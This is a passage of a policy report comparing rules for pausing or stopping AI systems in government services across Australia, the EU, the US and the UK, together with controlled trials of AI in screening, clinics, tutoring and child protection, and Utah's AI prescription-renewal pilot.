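The monitoring statements have a similar gap. Agencies must test their systems periodically, track drift against metrics they have chosen in advance, watch for unintended consequences, and monitor how well human oversight works. The notes include useful advice, such as giving people a way to contest outcomes and checking whether some groups have stopped using the service. But criterion 125, which covers setting the thresholds that trigger an alert, is only a "should". An agency could meet every requirement and measure drift each week without ever deciding how much drift is too much. Agencies must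 also have a process for handling incidents "promptly", but the statements set no deadline.

The decommissioning statements are all "musts", but they suit a planned retirement better than an emergency shutdown. Before shutting a system down, the agency must analyse the effects on its operations, including any alternative it needs to keep the service going, and inform the people affected. It must keep the system's compliance records for future audits and inquiries. Those records could help with redress, but the statements don't require the agency to reopen past decisions.

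The standard does not cover conventional automated decision-making, although agencies may choose to apply it there. Its requirements therefore probably would not have covered Robodebt's income averaging.

In June 2026 the government extended the standard to AI agents, which use other software to carry out multi-step tasks. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* is "best practice guidance" that agencies are "expected to apply". Under the addendum, agencies "must not progress beyond early design or experimental stages" until they have confirmed that their data are good and secure enough for the agent's level of autonomy, and they must monitor each agent continuously.

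For emergencies, the Digital Transformation Agency recommends kill switches and a return to the "last known safe state". Agencies set the minimum technical requirements for the switches. When retiring AI agents, an agency must shut down each one separately and remove or repurpose its tools, memory and logs. The main standard requires agencies to preserve compliance records, so they would need to copy the relevant logs first.

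### The EU's duty to suspend does not apply yet

The EU's AI Act is legally binding on both public bodies and companies. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI that decides school admissions, marks exams or assesses eligibility for public benefits, as well as AI in many medical devices. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it. A hospital or welfare agency that buys a system is normally the deployer.

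The main duty to stop using an AI system is in *Article 26* of the EU AI Act. If a deployer has "reason to consider" that a system, used according to its instructions, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority "without undue delay", and must suspend use of the system.

This threshold is low, since the deployer needs only a reason to think there may be a risk, not proof of harm. It is also vague, because the Act borrows its definition of risk from product safety law, where it means potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. Two officials with the same error figures could easily disagree about whether a system meets that definition. Guidelines may make this clearer, as a 2026 amendment requires the Commission to issue them for Article 26.

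Article 26 sets no time limit for the suspension and no conditions for resuming use. It also does not cover pending cases or those the system has already decided. Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, but a faulty welfare system may run for years before anyone proves the fault. An agency that kept logs for only six months might then be unable to identify the first people the system harmed.

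After a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights law, the deployer must inform the provider "immediately", and then the distributor or importer and the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident within 15 days of learning of it.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can ignore or reverse an output, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button that halts it "in a safe state". Standing still may be a safe state for a machine, but when a benefits service stops, nobody gets paid. The agency therefore has to work out what a safe state would be before it can use the button.

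Under *Article 79*, a market surveillance authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system. Separate rules cover live tests before a system goes on the market. After a serious incident in such a test, *Article 60* requires the provider to reduce the danger at once or suspend or end the test. The provider must also have a recall procedure ready. Authorities can also end a test under *Article 76*.

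The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to take effect in August 2026 for most public-sector uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as education and welfare, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the regulation, technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Article 79 has applied since August 2026, but until the high-risk requirements take effect, authorities have few rules for judging an AI system used in welfare or schools.

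Systems already in use when the requirements take effect have even longer to comply. Those intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030, unless their design changes significantly, in which case the requirements apply at once. This gives an agency some reason to launch early and then avoid significant changes to a weak design.

### The US duty to discontinue and how agencies applied it

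US federal agencies can already be required to stop using "high-impact" AI under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known by its number, M-25-21. Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, issued it on April 3, 2025. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Medical diagnosis, benefit decisions and the detection of benefit fraud are presumed to be high-impact, and having a human in the process does not exempt a system. The memorandum does not cover systems that follow only rules written by people, and neither do Australia's rules.

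Agencies must follow minimum practices for each high-impact use, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training and a route to appeal. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. If a use does not comply with these practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

This duty concerns an agency's procedures more than the system's results. An agency must stop using a system that has no appeals route, even if the system is accurate. It can keep using a poor system if it has completed every step and accepted the risk. The memorandum's overview also requires a plan to discontinue AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but lets the agency decide what level is appropriate. The impact assessment must compare the AI's expected benefits with the agency's existing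 process, and that comparison could supply a benchmark.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are of "limited scale and duration" and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still let people opt out and follow the practices, but only where possible or practicable. The exemption makes experiments easier, but it also removes the firm duty to follow the practices when an agency ought to be writing its halt criteria. The memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months for a pilot. Chief AI officers can also waive individual practices if complying would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". They must review each waiver yearly and publish a summary.

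Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document compliance. FedScoop asked 28 of them about their compliance and published the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. It had moved four others back to a pre-deployment stage or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply.

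Other agencies complied less convincingly. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed monitoring protocols still in progress and no completed independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified some systems as not high-impact, so the safeguards were no longer required. These systems included general-purpose Microsoft assistants at a national laboratory, and reclassifying those may well have been correct. The Departments of Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security were among the agencies that had posted no update and did not respond.

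The deadline led agencies to withdraw some systems. But FedScoop relied on the agencies' statements and inventories, and it gave no example of an agency stopping a system because its error rate had crossed a threshold. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so claimants cannot use it to force an agency to stop using a system. It also doesn't bind state welfare offices or local school districts.

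### Performance floors and update triggers in the UK

The UK's central model, set out in the Central Digital and Data Office's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), divides a rollout into a pilot, a managed beta with a limited number of users, a wider beta and live service. At the pilot gate, assessors ask what would cause the team to stop or redesign the system. Later gates require a rollback plan and a record that the team has rehearsed it.

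The model sorts services into four tiers by risk and sets minimum levels on four measures for each tier. A service below any of these minimums "must pause".

| Measure | Low risk | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs on a test set | 70% | 85% | 92% | 95% |
| Largest accuracy gap between protected groups | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Unsupported claims | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
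| Correct refusal of unsafe or out-of-scope requests | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

Benefits triage counts as high risk, and decisions with legal consequences or about vulnerable people count as critical. Departments may set stricter minimums but need a governance board's approval to set looser ones.

Numerical thresholds make the rule easier to apply, but these would not work as a complete halt rule because they don't come with a sample size. A high-risk system with a true accuracy of 90%, below its 92% floor, would pass a test of 250 cases about 17% of the time. The gap between groups is even harder to measure. If a group has 12 people in the sample, one more error lowers its accuracy by about eight points, which is more than the gap allowed for a high-risk service. Only critical services have to report the statistical uncertainty in their accuracy figure.

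The accuracy floor also applies to a prepared test set, the kind of test the Toronto kidney model passed before it failed on live patients. The floors can also permit many errors. With a 92% floor, a service that handles 100,000 cases a year could make 8,000 wrong decisions a year and keep operating.

In addition to the floors, CDDO sets triggers based on a service's live operation. A service should pause if the accuracy gap between groups widens over two monitoring cycles, if staff leave a drift alert unaddressed for more than one cycle, or if more than 5% of redress cases miss their deadline. It should also pause if running costs exceed 1.5 times those in the business case or if any safeguarding incident occurs. The most serious incidents must be reported to senior officials and the governance board within 24 hours.

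The model also treats five kinds of change to a system as reasons for review, even if no one has noticed a problem. The response depends on the tier:

| Change | High-risk service | Critical service |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions or settings | Board review, then a trial on part of the traffic | The same, plus a rollback rehearsal and respect for periods when changes are banned |
| Retraining | Full re-evaluation and expert review | Independent revalidation |
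| New version of the service's own model | Release to 5%, 25% and then 100% of traffic, with a kill switch | Quarterly recertification |
| Supplier changes its model | Pause and revalidate | Halt until revalidation and sign-off by the senior responsible owner |
| New reference material | Expert panel and factual checks | Expert and independent checks, including citations |

The supplier trigger is the strictest. It avoids the statistical problems of detecting a decline because the agency acts on the change itself instead of waiting for errors to accumulate. But an agency that rents a frequently updated model could face several halts a year and would need a working fallback for each. It would also need either a supplier willing to keep an old version available or enough staff to revalidate each new version.

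The model includes "mandatory" commitments and a "hard rule" against silent updates, but it is a self-described "reference release" and does not have the force of a statute.

### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, manufacturers normally need a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for AI software that manufacturers want to retrain regularly. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without returning to the FDA each time.

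The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the manufacturer describe the planned changes, set out how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a chest X-ray tool might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and specify the lowest sensitivity it would accept on a fixed test. If the retrained version failed, the manufacturer would record the failure and withhold the update.

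The guidance is advisory, but an authorised plan has legal force, and a manufacturer that wants to depart from the plan may need a new authorisation. The FDA can also require notice if a device does not work as intended under the plan. The halt criterion here applies to the update, so a hospital still needs its own rule for switching off a device that performs badly with its patients.

### Who should set the threshold

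| Rule | Who acts | Signal | How fast | Performance figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Agency standard | Agency (should) | Critical failure that the agency has defined | Automatically | None |
| EU Article 26 | Deployer (must, from December 2027 at the earliest) | Reason to think the system may present a risk | Report without undue delay; no limit for suspension | None |
| EU Article 79 | Operator, on an authority's order (must) | Authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act | 15 working days at most | None |
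| US M-25-21 | Federal agency (must) | Missing safeguards, or performance below an "appropriate level" | By April 3, 2026 for the first compliance check; no limit after that | None |
| CDDO model | Department (must, but not in statute) | Result below a floor, a pause trigger or a supplier's change | No limit for the pause; 24 hours to report the worst incidents | Yes, by risk tier |
| FDA change plan | Manufacturer (must, once authorised) | Update fails its planned tests | Before release | Set by the manufacturer, reviewed by the FDA |

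Most of these rules let whoever runs or makes the system set the threshold. There is a good case for this, since services in the same risk tier differ widely in how serious a needless halt or a missed harm would be, and in how good the staff's own decisions are. In the benefits office, 2% of the caseworkers' refusals are wrong. An AI with an 8% error rate would be wrong four times as often, yet CDDO's floor allows that rate for a high-risk service. A centrally set threshold can also give teams a reason to choose an easy test set, since a score of 92% satisfies the rule whether the cases are simple or hard.

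The case against letting agencies set their own thresholds for halting an AI system is that they pay for any halt, so they have a stake in where the threshold is set. Discretion also lets an agency set no threshold, which the Australian standard allows by making alert levels optional. Even well-meaning agencies may choose measures so different that nobody can pool their results to look for rare harms.

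CDDO also argues that unclear rules mainly cause departments to deploy nothing, because no one knows what is good enough. It offers no figures, but the claim is plausible for a cautious department. The argument gives even officials who want faster adoption a reason to favour fixed thresholds.

A central rule could reconcile the two positions by requiring every agency to set a threshold before launch, test it on enough cases, have someone outside the project approve it and publish it, while leaving the figure itself to the agency. The FDA's review of change plans already works somewhat like this, and Utah has written its gates for prescription renewal into an agreement with the company. Small bodies would still need help. A school district without a statistician is more likely to adopt a default figure than to derive its own, so central minimums are a useful starting point, as long as a service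 whose staff already do better has to meet that higher standard.

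## Controlled trials in clinics, classrooms and child protection

Last year's error rate soon becomes outdated, so an agency needs a fairer comparison. A controlled trial compares work with and without the AI over the same period and decides at random who gets which. An agency that introduces a system in steps already has some sites with the AI and others without it until the last step, so it only needs to choose the order of sites at random.

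### Drawing lots for the order of joining

If managers choose which offices go first, they will probably pick the most enthusiastic or best staffed, whose results may not apply to the rest. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, the agency instead draws lots to decide the order. All offices start without the AI, groups of them switch to it on fixed dates, and by the end every office has it.

Suppose 12 benefits offices join an AI rollout in four steps, three at a time, and the agency measures the share of claims each group decides wrongly over five quarters. A simpler claim form is also cutting that share everywhere by one percentage point a quarter, while the AI raises it by one point.

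| Offices | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | AI: 10% | AI: 9% | AI: 8% | AI: 7% |
| Group B | 10% | 9% | AI: 9% | AI: 8% | AI: 7% |
| Group C | 10% | 9% | 8% | AI: 8% | AI: 7% |
| Group D | 10% | 9% | 8% | 7% | AI: 7% |

Within the same quarter, offices with the AI made more errors than those without it. In quarter 2, group A, the only group with the AI, made errors in 10% of claims and the others in 9%, and the same gap appears in quarters 3 and 4. Averaging across quarters makes the AI appear to reduce errors. The ten figures with AI average 8% and the ten without it average 9%, and every group did better on average after joining than before. Both comparisons are biased because the AI figures come mostly from later quarters and so reflect more of the new form's effect.

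Quarters 1 and 5 allow no such comparison because all the offices are working the same way. The design therefore cannot isolate a fault that appears only at full use, such as a central helpdesk overloaded by 12 offices. It also cannot separate the AI's effect from that of anything introduced with it. If each office gets a week of extra training when it switches over, the training counts as part of the AI's effect. The effect may also change as staff get used to the system. In quarter 4, group A has had the AI for three quarters and group C for one, so an analysis that assumes a constant effect can misestimate that effect. With only three offices in a group, a strike at one could also distort the result.

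The agency can use each step to decide whether to continue, and the offices still waiting keep the old method in use. But the first decision relies on results from three offices over one quarter, and the timetable commits the agency to giving all 12 offices the AI before anyone knows whether it works. The agency should therefore write down in advance what would lead it to cancel the remaining steps. The trials described next randomised patients, staff, pupils or families instead of starting dates, so they kept a comparison group until the end.

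### A safety check in Swedish breast screening

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could reduce that work without missing more cancers. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to standard double reading.

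The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of a woman's last round. This rate is a good measure of harm but takes a long time to measure, so the researchers planned an earlier safety analysis of the cancers that screening detected. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång et al., 2023) reports this analysis, for which the researchers had set a lowest acceptable limit of more than 3 detected cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group.

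The AI group passed easily. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the result showed mainly that detection had not fallen. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

MASAI set a numerical safety limit in advance, but it was loose. Standard reading found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women, and the AI group could have found about 40% fewer and still passed. The check also came late, after about three-quarters of the women had joined. A check after the first 20,000 women would have had nearly a two-in-three chance of detecting a fall from 5.1 to 3 per 1,000 on an ordinary significance test.

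*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, narrowly met this standard. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, since the data are also compatible with a modest increase.

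Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, while specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both. The improvement was in invasive cancers and not in the earliest, in-situ kind, so the extra cancers caught are less likely to be ones that would never have caused trouble. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. For a service short of radiologists, that reduction would justify adopting the AI even if it were only as good as double reading.

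### Better records but no clear gain for patients in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its AI Consult tool checks what they enter in the patient's record and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which they are free to ignore.

Penda reached this design in steps. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes an early system of decision trees that gave reminders for some common conditions but could not handle the variety of cases. Penda then tried an assistant built on a language model. Care improved in some ways, but Penda redesigned the tool so that it would intervene at the right moments without overloading staff with alerts. A study of the new version covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. The tool reduced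 diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

Those figures measured the quality of decisions, not what happened to patients afterwards. PATH (2025), a global health non-profit, had already announced a randomised trial in March 2025 that would also look at treatment. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. They randomised staff rather than patients because a clinician who had learned from the AI's advice on one patient might use it on the next.

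The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%), but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, officers with the AI saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted difference could still be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

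The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to confirm a smaller benefit. Their estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Records improved, as in the earlier study. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan as good more often when the officer had the AI.

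The way officers responded to the AI's advice may partly explain why better advice didn't help patients more. Reviewers examined 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised a red alert. They judged 92% of its advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the reviewers considered the officer's choice unjustified in 72%.

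An independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial, but no numerical threshold required the trial to stop. The investigators set no formal stopping rule for efficacy, reasoning that the tool only advised clinicians, and they acknowledge that they had no preset safety framework either. At the rates the trial later recorded, those 1,000 patients would have included about 20 treatment failures and three or four deaths or hospital admissions. If the AI had doubled the failure rate, an ordinary significance test at that point would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting the increase.

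Nobody linked any of the 33 serious adverse events to the AI, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in deaths and admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and those in charge decided not to extend the trial.

### AI tutors in the classroom

A school trial can test whether an AI tutor does as well as a human tutor, or whether it does better than no extra help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial of the first kind with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. In online chats about maths, some pupils got help from a human tutor and others got messages drafted by an AI model. A human tutor checked every draft before the pupil saw it.

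The tutors approved 76.4% of drafts unchanged or with only a character or two altered. On the next topic, pupils in the AI group solved 66.2% of new problems, against 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. The trial was small and exploratory, so the 5.5-point gap is uncertain. The result also applies only to supervised AI, because tutors rewrote nearly a quarter of the drafts to some extent and the trial cannot show how pupils would have fared with the originals. A school that wanted to remove the supervision would need another trial, or at least another gate. In the meantime, the share of drafts that tutors rewrite would be a useful signal.

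In Nigeria, World Bank researchers De Simone and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested a six-week programme in which first-year senior secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4. Pupils offered the programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than the control group, a large effect for six weeks. But the control group had no equivalent sessions, so the figure combines the effect of the AI with that of extra lessons and a teacher's guidance. A ministry could reasonably use it to decide whether to fund the whole programme, but not to determine whether the AI was the part worth paying for or how pupils do once they lose access to it.

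### Two ways to randomise a child protection score

Child protection agencies in the US receive far more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. Douglas County, Colorado, introduced a tool that gives each report a score from 1 to 20 to help staff decide whether to send an investigator. The rollout began in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Staff decided half of the reports with the score and half without it, and researchers at Cornell University evaluated the results independently.

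In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report that the trial found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates. It had too little statistical power to detect effects on what later happened to the children, which was the main question. They attribute the low power to disruption from COVID-19 and to the method of randomisation, which assigned the score to teams by day. A family reported again could therefore move between groups, and after three reports it had an 87.5% chance of at least one decision made with the score. This left few repeatedly reported families as a clean control group.

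Grimon and Mills ran a trial of a similar tool in another Colorado county. They randomised households, so each family stayed in the same group no matter how often someone reported it. The tool used past records to estimate how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams did not have to follow the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they could see it.

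Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower. That result was barely significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had specified the six measures in advance but not the index that combines them. The hospital data are a strength because neither the tool nor the child protection staff produced them. If a score leads staff to investigate more children, they will find more maltreatment whether or not any child becomes safer.

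The overall rate of investigation did not change, but teams shifted investigations towards children at higher risk. Their notes suggest that the score left them more time to discuss the current report. With the score, they also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, though Black children made up only about 4% of the sample.

The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists outcomes such as the investigation rate and the time per decision, which could have been used in a halt criterion. The rollout seems not to have depended on the main findings. The county made the tool available for all children when the trial ended in March 2022, before it had the good evidence that the trial would provide. The hospital records that the researchers used run until June.

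### What silent trials have found

Most published silent trials come from hospitals, and they most often show that results on past data are too optimistic. The Toronto kidney model was an extreme case. A more typical one is *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, which tested an AI that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. From May to July 2025, the AI processed 884 new notes without affecting care. It did worse than on past notes, which the researchers attributed to changes in how doctors wrote notes and in the mix of patients.

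The AI agreed with human reviewers on whether the treatment had caused the problem in 87% of notes, but on how severe the problem was in only 62%. A hospital with similar results could let the AI flag possible side effects and have doctors grade their severity.

Silent trials can also test whether a system is fair and practical. In the second Toronto round, Kwong and colleagues found that the retrained model caught at least 95% of obstructed kidneys in every group they checked. It correctly cleared 60% of unobstructed kidneys in children with swelling on the right side but only 48% in those with swelling on the left, so the second group would have benefited less. Each prediction took under a minute. A questionnaire showed that families did not know enough about how doctors would use the AI, and the team took this into account in the final design.

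Silent trials work best when outcomes arrive quickly. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how a team at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London hid predictions of length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months and compared them each month with the actual stays. A silent trial of a foster care score would take two years to produce its first complete results.

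### How far the results carry

A trial measures the effect of an AI system together with the staff, rules and fallback around it. MASAI saved work by removing a second reader, so a country where one radiologist reads each scan cannot expect the same saving. Penda already had regular audits, peer review and performance feedback, which may have left less for the AI to improve. As Agweyu and colleagues point out, the same tool might do more in a clinic with fewer resources. It might also do less where nobody follows up on bad decisions.

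Child protection gives the clearest warning that a trial in one agency may not predict what happens in another. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomised trial of 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, in which supervisors received a risk score. Foster care placements and services increased for the children with the highest scores, and later reports of maltreatment fell. A trial in Colorado also found a benefit, but without more investigations or services for high-scoring children. Both results are encouraging, but a similar kind of score led one agency to intervene more and the other to choose its cases differently. A third county could not tell from these trials which to expect, so it would not know whether to budget for more foster places.

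Some results should hold up better than others as use expands. The Colorado teams investigated the same share of families with and without the score, so the children who benefited did not take investigators' time away from the control group. If they had, the gain could have shrunk once every family had a score. The Nairobi finding that clinicians often mishandle good advice probably also holds, since wider use would not make them read alerts more carefully.

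Safety findings from a trial apply less well to ordinary use. During a trial, part of the service still works without the AI, researchers follow up every patient, and someone notices mistakes in the setup. In Nairobi, a configuration error gave some control-group clinicians access to the AI, and the research team promptly spotted and corrected it. A clinic using the AI outside a trial has no research team watching for such errors.

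### Are trials too slow for models that keep changing?

MASAI's final results appeared in January 2026, nearly five years after the first woman joined. GPT-4o was an old model when the Nairobi results came out, and Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark". If an agency waited for a full trial of each version, the next version would arrive before the trial ended. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) cites Rosenthal and colleagues, who argue that the usual trial of a single fixed model no longer suits AI that changes after launch.

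The objection is right about outcomes that take years to appear, but the delay for other outcomes is shorter than it implies. The Nairobi team enrolled nearly 10,000 patients in 12 weeks and needed only two more weeks of follow-up. Analysis, writing and review took up most of the time between the last patient and publication, but an agency doesn't have to wait for publication to decide whether to widen use.

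Some findings still hold after a model is replaced. If clinicians ignore its advice because of their workload or the screen design, a new version that gives better advice will not solve the problem. An agency can also decline an update during a trial if the supplier keeps the old version available. The agency misses some improvement but knows what it is using.

Rosenthal and colleagues propose keeping the trial open instead, so developers can update the model under the trial's rules while monitoring continues. A public agency could do this by randomly assigning some cases to each new version and the rest to the current one. Suppose the agency decides 100,000 claims a year and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 2% to 3%. With an even split, it needs about 7,600 claims, which takes roughly four weeks. If it gives the new version only a tenth of claims to limit harm,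 it needs about 24,500, which takes three months. This assumes staff recheck the decisions quickly and accurately, and the rechecking would be the main cost.

Some updates need less testing than this. A silent run can catch a broken file format within days, before the version reaches the public. For features that influence what users do, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, on AI in women's reproductive health, calls for a silent phase, a pilot of how the tool fits into daily work, and then a study with a comparison group.

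These quicker methods still cannot show whether an update has increased a rare or slow harm. In breast screening, an agency would have to accept each new version based on the cancers found at screening, then keep counting interval cancers for years.

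## A pilot with numerical gates: AI prescription renewal in Utah

Utah is letting companies use AI to renew prescriptions for real patients. To check safety, doctors review every renewal before it is issued in the first phase, every renewal after it is issued in the second, and only a sample in the third. The first pilot, run by the telehealth company Doctronic, began with no pass mark for moving between phases. The second, run by the psychiatry clinic Legion Health, requires the AI to agree with doctors in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

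### How the state sets a rule aside

State law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024 the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the Department of Commerce, and allowed it to sign *regulatory mitigation agreements*. Under the Utah Code, such an agreement lets a company use AI despite a law or rule that might otherwise prevent it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the limits of this power. The agency that regulates the field, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign each agreement. An agreement covers one company, one product and a defined set of tasks for up to 12 months, and the AI office may extend it up to twice. Only the legislature or the regulating agency can change the rule permanently, and the pilots are meant to provide evidence on whether they should.

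The relief covers enforcement by the state, but patients can still sue. In Doctronic's case, the Division promised not to pursue the company for unlawful conduct, which includes practising without a licence, as long as it keeps to the agreement. The Division also promised not to enforce several professional conduct rules against doctors who only allow their names to be used for the AI's renewals and never deal with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the FAQ's assurance that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched".

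### What Doctronic's AI may do

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is called a draft, but the parties signed it in October 2025. The service went live in January 2026. The signed list has 192 drugs, though press reports put the number at 191 or "approximately 190". It includes vitamin D, antacids, antidepressants, birth control and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so the harm from a wrong renewal could range from trivial to fatal. The AI office later removed butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, one of the two heart-rhythm drugs that the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped testing in 1989.

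The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Patients first prove their identity and upload a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription. Next it asks patients what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to the patient's pharmacy.

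A case can reach a doctor in three ways. The AI must escalate it if the patient's condition is too complex, the information conflicts or there are signs of a complication. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI, can also refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

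The agreement divides the pilot into three phases:

| Phase | Cases | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, after the event |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus escalated cases every quarter |

Use is supervised in phase one and becomes independent in phase two, because a wrong renewal can then reach the patient before any doctor sees it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in phase two, but under the agreement such sampling starts in phase three.

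The plan has no silent trial. Doctronic's proposal relied on the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Two of the company's founders co-wrote the study. It also tested the diagnosis of new complaints, which is a different task from judging whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

Every month Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed with each kind of decision, and any complaints. It must also report harm to patients from a renewal, but only harm "of which Participant becomes aware". The agreement does not require it to ask patients afterwards whether they were harmed.

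### Gates without a pass mark

The agreement requires Doctronic to "benchmark" certain measures in each phase. In phase one, these are the share of requests the AI approves, how often its decisions match those of the reviewing doctors, and the share of renewals that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed.

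None of these measures has a target value, and for some it is unclear which direction is good. A higher approval rate could mean that the AI has become more useful or that it is wrongly approving more renewals.

The original test for leaving phase one was a count of cases, which the FAQ confirms was 250 filled prescriptions. The FAQ also says that tools in Utah's clinical pilots must usually reach a numerical agreement rate, and that missing a benchmark "stops the advance". Doctronic's agreement sets no such rate.

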